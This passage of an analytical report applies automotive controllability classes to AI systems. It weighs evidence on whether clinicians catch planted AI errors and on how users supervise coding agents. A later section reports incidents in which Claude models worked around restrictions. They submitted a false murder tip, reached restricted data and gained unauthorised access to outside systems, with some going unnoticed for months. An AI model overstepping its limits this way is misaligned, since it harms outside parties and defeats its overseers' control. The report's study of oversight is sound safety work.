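Otten and colleagues write that the requirements checker's errors will be "detected immediately" because the engineer approves each change. That may be true of obvious mistakes, but a busy engineer could easily approve a less obvious one. For example, the tool might change "the machine shall stop within two seconds" to "the machine shall begin to stop within two seconds", which is just as clear as the original.

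Their legal example shows the same problem in reverse. The system only gives an answer, which the user is free to ignore, so its role is advisory. Otten and colleagues rate it as fully automated because the users can't tell whether the answer is right. This is a sensible judgement, but it is about controllability rather than autonomy. If a lawyer used the same system and checked its conclusions, the rating would presumably be lower, although the software would be just as autonomous.

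A single advisory system can make errors at both extremes of controllability. Schnitzer and colleagues describe a neural network that looks for a type of ground fault in power grids that can start wildfires and is hard to identify even for specialists. When the network detects a fault, it alerts a person, who has full authority over what to do. That person can check the measurements before shutting anything down, so a false alarm can be caught in time. If the network misses a fault, the person gets no alert to react to.

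An autonomous system can also be easy to control. For example, an AI agent (a system that carries out a series of actions with software tools) might reorganise a company's archive without asking for approval. It might copy one folder an hour to its new location, tell the staff who use the archive about each change, and keep the original in place for a month. The staff would have weeks to notice a mistake and could reverse it in minutes.

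Otten and colleagues' matrix might still give this agent a modest risk level, because its mistakes are reversible and therefore low impact. Autonomy is also much easier to determine in advance than how many people would notice an error, which suits a framework meant for quick assessments. Advice that nobody can check is the larger danger, because an analyst who follows the level definitions literally would rate it as assisted or guided. The US military's software categories avoid part of this problem by putting some displays that require immediate action from an operator in the same category as semi-autonomous control software.

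### Three worked cases

The numbers in these cases are invented for illustration. To estimate controllability, an analyst can multiply the chances of success at each stage:

*share who avoid the harm = share who notice × share of those who respond correctly × share of those whose response works in time*

The success rates at the three stages multiply. If 95% of people succeed at each stage, only 86% avoid the harm, which is C3. C2 requires 90%, so about 96.5% must succeed at each stage.

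| Wrong output and specified harm | Who can act | Time available | Time needed | Share avoiding the harm | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose 2.2 times too high, serious injury | Nurse | 3 minutes | 1 minute | 63% | C3 |
| Dose 10 times too high, serious injury | Nurse | 3 minutes | A few seconds | 97% | C2 |
| Benefit refused, rent unpaid | Claimant | 30 days | 41 days | None | C3 |
| Benefit refused, money permanently lost | Claimant | 60 days | 13 days | 36% | C3 |
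| Files deleted but backed up, permanent loss | Staff who use the files, IT department | 30 days | Time to miss the files, plus 1 hour | 97% | C2 |
| Files and backups deleted, permanent loss of any file | Employee watching the agent | Less than a second | 1 minute | None | C3 |

In the first case, a hospital tool calculates doses from body weight. The patient weighs 132 pounds (60 kilograms), but the tool reads this as 132 kilograms and suggests 2.2 times the correct dose. The nurse has plenty of time to recalculate the dose before giving the injection. Suppose half of nurses recalculate it, and 95% of those find the error. Of the other half, 30% stop because the dose looks odd. Overall, about 63% avoid the harm. If a second nurse checks independently with the same chance of success, the figure rises to 86%, which is still C3. A second nurse who sees the first one's answer would probably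 raise it less.

If the tool suggests ten times the correct dose, the nurse might have to open several extra vials, and nearly every nurse would stop. A larger error can therefore be easier to control, whereas a runaway car becomes harder to control the faster it accelerates. For a tool like this, the analyst should look for errors large enough to injure someone but small enough to seem normal.

In the benefit case, the software attributes another person's income to the claimant and refuses the claim. The letter takes 5 days to arrive. The claimant needs 5 days to understand it and get advice, and 3 days to collect payslips. The office then takes 28 days to decide the appeal. The rent is due after 30 days, so even a claimant who does everything right will miss it.

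The claimant has a better chance of avoiding a permanent loss of the money, because the deadline for appealing is 60 days. Suppose 90% of claimants read the letter, half of those realise that the refusal is an error and appeal, and 80% of the appeals succeed. Then 36% would avoid the permanent loss. If the letter stated the income figure, the share of readers who appeal might rise to 85% and the share of appeals that succeed to 95%, but still only 73% of claimants would avoid the loss. Either result puts the refusal in the same controllability class as a fault that most drivers couldn't control, even though a claimant has 60 days to react and a driver has seconds.

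In the third case, a company asks an AI agent to free up storage space, and the agent deletes a folder of 60,000 files in five minutes. A separate system makes a backup every night and keeps it for 30 days. If there is a 98% chance that someone notices the folder is gone within that time, and 99% of attempts to restore it work, staff prevent a permanent loss in 97% of such incidents. Although the agent acted without approval, it gets a better controllability class than the tool whose suggestion a nurse had to approve.

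That rating wouldn't apply to every file, because staff would lose anything they had created since the last backup, and they might not look for old tax records until the backup had expired. If the agent could delete the backups too, even an employee who was watching would lose 12,000 files in the minute it took to notice, understand and stop the deletion.

The backup counts as an external measure because it is separate from the agent and the agent can't alter it. A recycle bin built into the agent's software would be a safety mechanism within the system under analysis. As with the monitor in the runaway car, the analyst should first rate the deletion as if the recycle bin didn't exist, and then decide how reliable the recycle bin has to be.

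### Harm to money, data and rights

Only the hospital case clearly involves physical injury, the kind of harm that ISO 26262 covers. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, by Philip Koopman and William Widen, uses the broader concept of loss, which it defines as any adverse outcome, including damage to property, the environment or the system itself, injury to people or animals, and "negative societal externalities". The benefit money and the deleted files fit this definition fairly easily. The definition doesn't explicitly mention rights, but the paper's concept of a safety constraint, a limit that stakeholders impose on a system, can include legal and ethical requirements.

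Koopman and Widen's definition of risk also includes patterns of losses, such as many related losses or losses that fall unfairly on one group. An average controllability figure can hide such a pattern. If half the claimants have a 60% chance of getting their money back and the other half, who struggle with official letters, have a 12% chance, the average is still 36%. They would treat the unequal pattern as a concern in itself, even if each loss was small.

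The controllability question applies to these wider losses with little change, because an analyst can specify a missed rent payment as easily as a collision. But the severity classes are based on a scale of physical injuries, so an organisation can't look up an ASIL for a benefit refusal and would need its own severity scale.

Khlaaf adapts the severity categories of the US military's MIL-STD-882E for AI systems. In one example, a language model produces text that is biased against certain groups. Khlaaf rates the severity as "critical", a category that includes discriminatory harm and serious errors affecting many people, and the likelihood as "occasional", between one in 1,000 and one in ten. The example combines these two ratings and has no separate rating for whether anyone could react in time.

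### Whether the classes are worth keeping

To use the percentages behind the classes, an analyst has to know who the drivers are and what situation they are in. A general-purpose AI model has no defined set of users or situations, and the same model may answer a pharmacist, a worried parent and a student who is only curious.

The mix of users alone can change the controllability class. Suppose 98% of specialists would catch a certain wrong answer, but only 60% of other users would. If specialists make up 80% of users, about 90.4% of all users catch it, which is C2. If specialists make up 75%, 88.5% catch it, which is C3. The company that built the model may not know what share of users are specialists or what share catch the error, and both could change within a month.

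Khlaaf thinks general-purpose models have too many applications for their risks to be evaluated as a whole. Aviation authorities don't certify a generic vehicle for every possible use, and Khlaaf proposes assessing AI one application at a time too. Each assessment would start from an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which the system should work properly. Developers of automated cars already write these for roads and weather. Khlaaf's version also covers the field of use, the people involved and the way the system's output reaches them.

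Assessing controllability includes considering the role of any "human in the loop", such as correcting errors, carrying responsibility or slowing the process down. An analyst can count on someone to catch an error only if the job includes looking for errors, so a person's presence doesn't by itself justify a good rating.

Even for a single application, the numbers may be unreliable. Khlaaf argues that nobody can quantify the failures of machine-learning models as engineers do for conventional control systems, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Khlaaf also warns that borrowing safety terms without the rigour behind them gives a false sense of assurance. A label such as "C2" could give that false assurance if it were based only on a guess like the ones in the table.

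The argument for keeping the classes is that they require the analyst to specify the harm, name the person who could prevent it, and compare the time that person needs with the time available. Writing only that "a human reviews the output" does none of this. The comparison can also settle a case without percentages. The claimant can't prevent the missed rent payment, however many people read their letters carefully, because preventing it would take 41 days and only 30 are available.

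Without percentages, controllability is also easier to rate than the likelihood of an AI error, because the analyst assumes that the error has happened. For a narrow use, analysts can even measure it. A hospital could plant the same wrong dose in a simulated shift for 29 nurses who don't know about it. If none of them gave it, the hospital could be 95% confident that more than 90% of similar nurses would catch that error. The result wouldn't apply to other errors, which a new version of the model might make.

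The false-precision objection is much stronger against C1 and C2 ratings than against C3. The permanent loss of benefit money would still be C3 if twice as many claimants succeeded. The backed-up files are C2 only because of an assumed 98% chance that someone notices they are missing, and at 90% they would be C3. It therefore makes sense to use C3 freely as a warning not to rely on people, but to give C1 or C2 only for a defined use, with evidence about its actual users. Without that evidence, an analyst can leave out the class and record only the two times and the person able to act.

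### AI components inside a vehicle

Most of these difficulties disappear when the AI is part of a car, because ISO 26262 already covers the people, situations and injuries involved. Engineers rate how controllable the car would be if the neural network were wrong, rather than rating the network by itself. The network's safety requirements then inherit the ASIL of the resulting safety goal. A pedestrian detector whose failure leads to an ASIL D event therefore has ASIL D requirements, but the same software would have no ASIL requirements if it were used to sort photos.

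In December 2024, ISO published guidance for AI components in road vehicles as ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It covers only mass-produced vehicles and concentrates on machine learning. It extends ISO 26262 for AI systems that malfunction, and ISO 21448 for those that work as designed but not well enough. It leaves hazard analysis and risk assessment to the existing vehicle standards, so it doesn't change how engineers choose a controllability class.

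It adds a way to meet the safety requirements once a component has them. Developers define the range of inputs the AI must handle, turn the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements for the AI, and manage the training data as carefully as the software. They then test the system, analyse the causes of its errors and keep monitoring it after the car goes on sale. Abbaspour and colleagues note that problems found on the road can also lead to new requirements for the AI. Because applications vary and the technology changes quickly, ISO doesn't prescribe detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptable risk. Each project has to argue, with evidence, that its AI is safe enough.

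*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg et al., 2025) applies controllability to a neural network that estimates how much charge is left in a battery. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment. A reading stuck at 60% looks normal, so the driver has no reason to react. The design therefore adds a simple non-AI monitor that checks voltage and temperature and blocks the estimate if it could lead to dangerous overheating. The neural network falls under ISO/PAS 8800, and the monitor under ISO 26262.

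The strict safety requirements can apply to the monitor alone only if it can intervene in every type of dangerous AI failure. Otherwise, as Skoglund and colleagues point out, some of those requirements still apply to the AI. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) suggests pairing an AI component responsible for an ASIL D function with a monitor built to a lower level, such as ASIL B. Under ISO 26262's rules for dividing requirements, that works only if the AI independently meets ASIL B too. If developers can't show that the AI meets any ASIL, the monitor has to meet ASIL D.

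The new guidance also depends on earlier work that may not have been done. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) notes that the guidance assumes the safety analyses are finished and the requirements for the whole system are written down. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the guidance also assumes that engineers have broken down the vehicle's acceptable risk into measurable targets for the AI, which they have not done for Level 3 systems.

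People can also have to go through an AI to use the controls that would avoid harm. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, tested Talk2Drive, open-source software in which a language model turns a driver's spoken instructions into commands for the car. They gave each of four models 30 spoken instructions. Some responses took less than 0.1 seconds, but some of the more capable models took many seconds, and one model refused an instruction to stop.

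If the driver relies on such a system to brake, the model's delay adds to the time needed to stop. A car at 50 km/h travels about 70 metres in five seconds. A driver with a brake pedal can use the pedal instead, so the fault may still be controllable. In a car without pedals or any other means of stopping, the passenger could not prevent a crash if the model refused to brake.

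## Evidence on whether people catch and stop AI errors

The dosing, benefit and file-deletion cases used invented figures for how many people notice an AI error, respond correctly and respond in time. Researchers have partly measured how often people notice errors and respond correctly, in experiments mostly with doctors. For AI agents, the most detailed figures on how often people step in come from a company that sells such agents.

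### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

Experimenters can test whether people notice an AI's errors by planting some in its advice and counting how many people still reach the right answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an early example, a 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Many radiologists followed the wrong suggestions, which clearly showed automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without checking it enough.

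Newer experiments use advice from language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do and how to check their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could look at ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases for half of the physicians. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research.

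The physicians who received only sound recommendations chose the right leading diagnosis in 90.5% of cases. The group that received some recommendations with planted errors did so in 76.1%, but that figure includes the three cases in which their recommendations were sound. If they did as well on those three as the first group, they were right in only about 62% of the cases with a planted error.

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) tested 20 radiology residents on 15 fictional breast-imaging cases. For each case, the residents read a written report, without images, and an AI estimate of the cancer risk that was either sensible or wrong by at least 33 percentage points. They then chose the next step, such as a biopsy or a return to annual screening.

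*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) tested professionals on a dermatology task and non-experts on an art task. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared how tutors and people recruited online made tutoring decisions with AI suggestions and how they made them without.

| People making the decision | Right despite wrong AI advice | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists (2023) | 20% | 80% with right advice |
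| Very experienced radiologists (2023) | 46% | 82% with right advice |
| Physicians trained in using AI | About 62% (estimate) | 91% with sound advice |
| Early-stage radiology residents | 45% | 77% with right advice |
| Advanced radiology residents | 89% | 91% with right advice |
| Dermatology professionals | 44% | 51% without AI |
| Non-experts judging art | 34% | 51% without AI |
| Tutors shown only the AI's answer | 34% | Significantly higher without AI |

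If each of these errors could have injured someone, every row would be rated C3, because fewer than 90% of the decisions were right. The advanced residents came closest to 90%, with 67 right decisions out of 75, but only ten people made those decisions, far too few to tell reliably whether the group is above or below 90%.

The size of the drop is less informative than it looks. Right advice helps people, so a fall from 91% to 62% combines the loss of that help with the damage done by the wrong advice. The last three rows avoid this problem by comparing people with others, or with themselves, working without AI. They also show that much of the failure has nothing to do with trusting a machine. A rough model is:

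*share right despite wrong advice ≈ share right without AI × share of those who keep their answer*

In the dermatology task, people were right 51% of the time without AI, and on average they kept 85% of their right answers when the AI contradicted them. Multiplying these figures suggests they would be right 43% of the time when the AI was wrong, close to the 44% observed. Even if they had resisted all the bad advice, they would have been right only about half the time, so a reviewer who can't do the task alone is a poor safeguard even if they are sceptical of the AI.

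Scepticism also leads people to reject correct advice. When the dermatology participants were wrong and the AI was right, they took its advice only 10% of the time, compared with 31% in the art task. In the art task, the people who best resisted misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was right.

### Doubting the advice and still following it

Dusunceli Atman and colleagues also asked the residents to rate their confidence in each AI estimate from 1 to 5. Among advanced residents, the median fell from 5 for sensible estimates to 1 for wrong ones. Among early-stage residents, it fell only from 4 to 3. The early-stage residents seem to have doubted the wrong estimates, but often not enough to overrule the AI. When the AI gave a low risk for a malignant case, they chose the right next step 48% of the time, compared with 92% when the estimate was sensible.

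Measures that help people notice AI errors won't necessarily help those who have already noticed them. The early-stage residents probably needed either more knowledge of breast imaging or permission to trust the knowledge they had. Completing more training was the only factor in the analysis that predicted resistance to wrong advice, but the study compared existing groups, so it can't show that the training caused the difference.

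General training about AI was not enough for the physicians in Pakistan, but a warning attached to the particular answer may do more. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians and planted errors in advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Accuracy cues raised the average score by 7.6 percentage points.

Lack of time explains little of this. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, several hundred times as long as a driver has to correct a sideways pull.

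### Errors that the AI made by itself

Half of the advice was wrong in the Pakistan trial and the study of residents, and 30% was wrong in the mammography experiment after the opening run of cases. Few hospitals would keep a tool that failed so often. It's hard to know whether these experiments overstate or understate how many errors people would catch in practice. People who see errors this often may become suspicious and catch more than they would after months of good advice. But experimenters tend to choose errors that mislead, and volunteers may check less carefully when there is no real patient.

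Some studies use the errors an AI system makes on its own. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology were given 16 questions each. For each question, they answered alone, then saw an AI answer with citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and answered again. The share of right answers rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 of their errors and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

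The decisions relevant to controllability are the 48 in which a physician had been right and the AI was wrong. The physicians kept their answer in 31 of them (65%). They did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the citations supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a citation did support it.

Physicians here often gave up a correct answer when the AI cited sources, although citations are meant to help people check answers. It is unclear whether the citations caused this, because a physician who already found the AI's answer plausible may have judged its sources more generously. The physicians had also committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. People who see the AI's answer first might resist it less because they have no answer of their own to defend. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education,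 cites research in which people deferred more to an AI when its output was harder to verify.

An AI tool can improve people's average accuracy even if they remain bad at catching its mistakes. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) asked eight pathologists to examine 115 throat biopsies with and without an AI tool. Thirty-nine showed invasive cancer, so the group had 312 chances to find it. They missed it about 54 times without the tool and 35 times with it.

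The tool misclassified six of the cancers. The eight pathologists had 48 chances between them to correct it and missed 19, a success rate of 60%. However, the same pathologist had found the cancer when working alone in only five of those 19 cases. The other slides were hard for everyone, partly because of damage or the angle of the cut. The tool had marked its answers on all six cancers as low-confidence, but the less experienced pathologists still followed them.

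In a study of ear disease, *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments and then saw an AI's diagnosis. They corrected 384 wrong diagnoses and changed 46 right ones to wrong ones. In 33 of the 46, their first diagnosis had matched the AI's, so they can't have gone wrong by adopting its answer. In the other 13, the AI's answer might have led them to abandon a right diagnosis. Such cases can be few when an AI is usually right, even if clinicians are easily swayed.

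### Where professionals resisted bad advice

The best evidence on the other side comes from intensive care. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 228 US critical care physicians each treated up to six difficult hypothetical or recorded cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, by deciding on fluids and on drugs that raise blood pressure. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment in advance. The AI's recommendations did well on average in earlier patient records but were often poor in these cases.

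Physicians who saw a single AI-recommended treatment chose an optimal one in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the AI. When the recommendation was weak, many chose a similar but better treatment, which suggests that they used the recommendation as a starting point for their own reasoning. One participant felt as if someone were watching and judging the decision, and so spent more time thinking about the patient.

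The AI's advice still influenced the physicians. They chose the exact treatment it recommended in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians, and this increase was no smaller when the advice was poor. Unaided physicians were right 47.1% of the time, and the difference between that and 56.3% could be due to chance. The result shows that bad advice does not necessarily make experts less accurate, but even 56.3% is far below the 90% that C2 requires.

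People may also be more willing to contradict a machine than a colleague. In many breast-screening programmes, two readers examine each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compares second readers who followed an AI with those who followed a person. When the first reading was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if the first reader was the AI. But the AI raised more false alarms, so final accuracy was lower when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a person did (85.0%).

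Treatment options for sepsis differ by degree, so the physicians could adjust the AI's advice, which gave them a reason to think for themselves. A radiologist assigning a mammogram to a category can only accept or reject the suggestion. This might explain part of the difference between the studies, along with the physicians' experience and the difficulty of the cases. No single rate of catching errors applies to all doctors or to everyone who uses AI.

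### Whether people lose the skill to catch errors

If people can catch only the errors they could have avoided alone, any loss of skill makes the AI harder to control. The most often cited evidence is a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) summarises it as finding that doctors' unaided detection got worse after they had routinely worked with AI. At four Polish centres, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards.

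That is a relative fall of about a fifth. If it reflects a real loss of skill, a doctor would be about a fifth less likely to find an adenoma that the AI missed, assuming the doctor paid as much attention with the AI on as with it off. A hospital that relies on doctors to catch what the AI misses would then have a weaker backup than when it bought the system.

There are good reasons to doubt that lost skill explains the whole fall. The researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to work with AI, so other changes over the same period could have contributed, such as changes in the mix of patients or in the number of procedures each doctor did in a day. Once a centre has AI, the patients it examines without AI may also differ from those it examines with it. A before-and-after comparison can't distinguish a lasting loss of skill from a habit of looking less carefully, which a doctor might reverse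 within days of being told about it.

The study also didn't test whether doctors caught the AI's errors. A doctor who finds fewer adenomas alone may still find more with AI than they ever did without it, so patients could be better off overall. The decline would matter most when the AI is unavailable, or when it misses something without flagging low confidence. A randomised study that measured both doctors' unaided detection and their ability to correct planted AI misses, over a year or more, would resolve much of this uncertainty.

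Trainees, by contrast, may never acquire the skill. The early-stage residents who followed wrong risk estimates had not yet learned enough to overrule them. If their hospital gives them AI advice on every case from the first week, it isn't clear when they would learn. The colonoscopy study doesn't test this, because its doctors had already learned to work without AI.

### How often people approve and interrupt AI agents

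Noticing an AI agent's error may not be enough to prevent harm, because the agent may already have acted. The most detailed published data on how people supervise agents come from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The data cover users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and almost a million individual actions by agents that other companies built on Claude models, from late 2025 to early 2026.

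Claude Code normally asks the user to approve each action, but users can choose to have all actions approved automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops).

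The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to step in but also limits how much the agent can do. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length (exceeded by only one turn in a thousand) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Few people will watch a screen closely for that long, and experience with supervised driving suggests they would become less attentive as the agent became more reliable.

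### Why fewer approvals need not mean less control

Simon Willison, a software developer, argues that people who have to click "OK" every few steps stop paying attention. *The human in the loop illusion*, published in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's requests.

The 93% approval rate alone doesn't show that reviewers are careless. If 93% of the requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 93% of all requests, and so would someone who approved that share at random. To tell them apart, researchers would have to plant harmful requests among the ordinary ones, as the medical experiments do with bad advice.

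The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions and one of them damages a file. A user who approves all 200 may barely be reading by the time the harmful one comes up, and might stop it 30% of the time. Another user approves nothing but watches the results. If that user notices the damage 70% of the time and can repair it in 90% of those cases, the damage is repaired 63% of the time. The second user therefore has more control, even without approving any actions.

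The comparison reverses if the action can't be undone. When an agent sends a confidential email to the wrong person, watching the results comes too late, and the only protection is the 30% chance of catching the mistake beforehand. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the agents' actions were irreversible, but that is about 8,000 actions in its sample.

Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary. The rise in interruptions supports this, but it doesn't show that these users catch more errors. Only 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, had got stuck or was doing too much, and some happened because users had what they needed. Experienced users interrupted 9% of turns, which suggests they stopped Claude to correct or inform it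 in roughly 3%.

Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Automatic approval is off by default, so some of the growth in its use may come only from people finding the setting.

Claude stopped to ask a question more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. These pauses are a useful safety mechanism within the agent, like the recycle bin in the file-deletion case. But an analyst shouldn't count them as evidence that the user would notice an error, because the dangerous errors are those where the agent doesn't stop to ask.

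Claude's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of times staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The most likely explanation is that Claude made fewer mistakes that needed correcting. Staff could also have been checking less, and the success rate doesn't rule this out because Claude judged whether each task had succeeded.

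In agents built by other companies, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. These figures are probably too high, because Claude, which classified the actions, sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. For privacy reasons, Anthropic couldn't check Claude's classifications by reading the underlying conversations. Some of the riskiest actions may also have been tests rather than real work.

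Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that need little supervision, and it cites these findings to argue against rules that would require people to approve every action. The argument may be right, but outsiders can't verify the data behind it. Errors are also unusually easy to catch in programming, as Anthropic acknowledges, because a programmer can test code by running it. A lawyer who delegates a contract to an agent can't test it in a similar way.

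### Actions that went unnoticed for months

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website set up by the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic notified them 81 days later, on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). They then found it in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and not forwarded to them.

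If the specified harm is that detectives waste time on a false lead, someone at Anthropic could have prevented it with a phone call before the police acted on the tip. The call would have taken minutes, and weeks were available. But nobody who knew the tip was false had noticed that the model had sent it, so faster reactions would have made no difference. The website's spam handling, which had nothing to do with Anthropic, kept the tip from the detectives.

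The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026. Claude had also run commands on a server, submitted another sensitive form, reached restricted data and got around a web tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude couldn't complete its task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic notified the agencies and described the real-world impact as minimal.

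*Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean developers' forum summary of the report, reports that Anthropic thinks clearer limits in the test tasks might have prevented some of the failures. It adds that Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had checked its security and monitoring.

An earlier set of incidents took even longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during security tests. The test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. The timeline of the discovery was:

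- **January 2026:** an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to an outside system.
- **By 30 July:** Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of tests and disclosed three other incidents. The search missed a group of records that included the January case.
- **August:** staff came across the missing records while preparing material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. They searched these records too and found the January incident, about seven months after it happened.
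- **9 September:** Anthropic published its assessment. By then it had notified everyone affected.

The people running the tests believed that nothing Claude did could reach the outside world, so they had little reason to watch for it. Knight Capital's staff similarly had little reason to watch the warning emails they received, because nobody had designed them as alerts. In both cases, a record of the problem existed long before anyone used it.

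Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. At one minute per record, a person working full time would have needed about 77 years to do that review. At this scale, people can notice an agent's errors only if other software finds them first, so whether they react in time depends on how well that software works and how soon somebody runs it.

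The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Dividing four by 481 million would not give a reliable estimate of the risk, because many of the records came from settings in which Claude could not reach an outside system. The first search also showed that a scan can miss an incident. The published cases show that an agent can act on real systems for months before anyone notices, but not how often this happens, particularly at companies that have not searched their records.

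## Giving people the time and means to intervene

People are more likely to stop a harmful AI decision if they need less time to react or have more time available. The table sorts common measures by the step they improve.

| Step | Measures | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Alerts and logs | Useless if nobody who could recognise the error reads them |
| Understanding | Inputs, sources and reasons that a person can check | Don't replace knowledge the person lacks |
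| Acting | Authority to overrule the system, a stop control | Don't reverse what has already happened |
| Having more time | Delays, staged execution, spending caps, backups, undo | Don't reveal the error |

Logs are of little use until someone searches them. Knight Capital's warning emails and Anthropic's records of its agents both contained signs of trouble that nobody acted on in time. An alert also has to reach someone who can tell that something is wrong, which in the case of a wrongly refused benefit is the claimant rather than the clerk.

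A person can check an AI's reason if they can compare it with something they know independently of the AI. If the dosing tool displayed "132 kg" next to the dose, a nurse looking at a 60-kilogram patient could spot the error without calculating anything. Citations are less useful if the reader has no time to open them.

People can also act sooner if they have the authority to overrule the tool themselves. The nurse had three minutes before the injection. If only a doctor may overrule the tool, and finding one takes ten minutes, the nurse can notice the error and still be too late.

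A spending cap limits the loss even if nobody notices the error. If a purchasing agent can spend at most €500 a day and starts ordering the wrong parts on a Friday evening, the company can lose no more than €2,000 by Monday evening. Other measures postpone the harm. The benefits office could make provisional payments until it decides an appeal, so that the claimant can pay the rent on day 30 even if the decision comes on day 41.

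Staged execution means letting software handle a small share of cases before it handles them all. How much this helps depends on how staff discover the error. Suppose the software wrongly refuses 5% of the office's 1,000 weekly claims, and staff discover this only when the first appeal succeeds, after 41 days. By then, the software has wrongly refused about 290 people. If it had handled only a tenth of the claims, it would have wrongly refused about 29.

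But if staff discover the error from an unusual refusal rate, they need about 576 decisions to distinguish it from chance. About 29 of those decisions will be wrong refusals at either speed, so staging only gives staff more time to look at the figures.

### How long to hold an email

A delay can turn an uncontrollable error into a controllable one. In a hypothetical example, a company's AI agent emails a contract to the wrong customer. The harm is that this customer reads another customer's prices. The email normally leaves in less than a second, so nobody can stop it.

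Now suppose the company's mail server holds every message from the agent to an outside address and notifies the employee responsible. Employees look at these notices after 5 minutes on average. Their waiting times follow an exponential distribution, so most look fairly soon but a few take much longer. They then need 1 minute to read the notice and cancel the message. If a share *r* of employees recognise the mistake and the hold lasts *h* minutes, where *h* is at least 1, the share who prevent the harm is

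*r × (1 − e^(−(h − 1)/5))*

| Length of hold | If 90% recognise the mistake | If 95% recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5 minutes | 50% | 52% |
| 10 minutes | 75% | 79% |
| 20 minutes | 88% | 93% |
| 30 minutes | 89.7% | 95% |

With a 20-minute hold and 95% recognition, the error moves from C3 to C2. If only 90% of employees recognise the mistake, no hold is long enough to reach C2, because the share who catch it in time stays below 90%. Once the hold is 20 minutes long, the company gains more by making the mistake easier to see than by adding another 10 minutes. For instance, it could show the recipient's name beside the name in the contract.

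An undo button that recalls the email after delivery would be much less effective than a delay, because the customer may already have read the prices. For a deleted folder, undo can work as well as a delay if nobody needs the files before they are restored.

Like the backup in the file-deletion case, the hold counts towards controllability only if the mail server is separate from the agent and the agent can't release its own messages.

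### What makes an AI system controllable under ISO/IEC TS 8200

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), usually called TS 8200, covers the technical side of intervention. It defines controllability as the property of an AI system that allows a controller to intervene in its functioning. The controller is an authorised person or another external agent, such as a second piece of software, but not the AI system itself.

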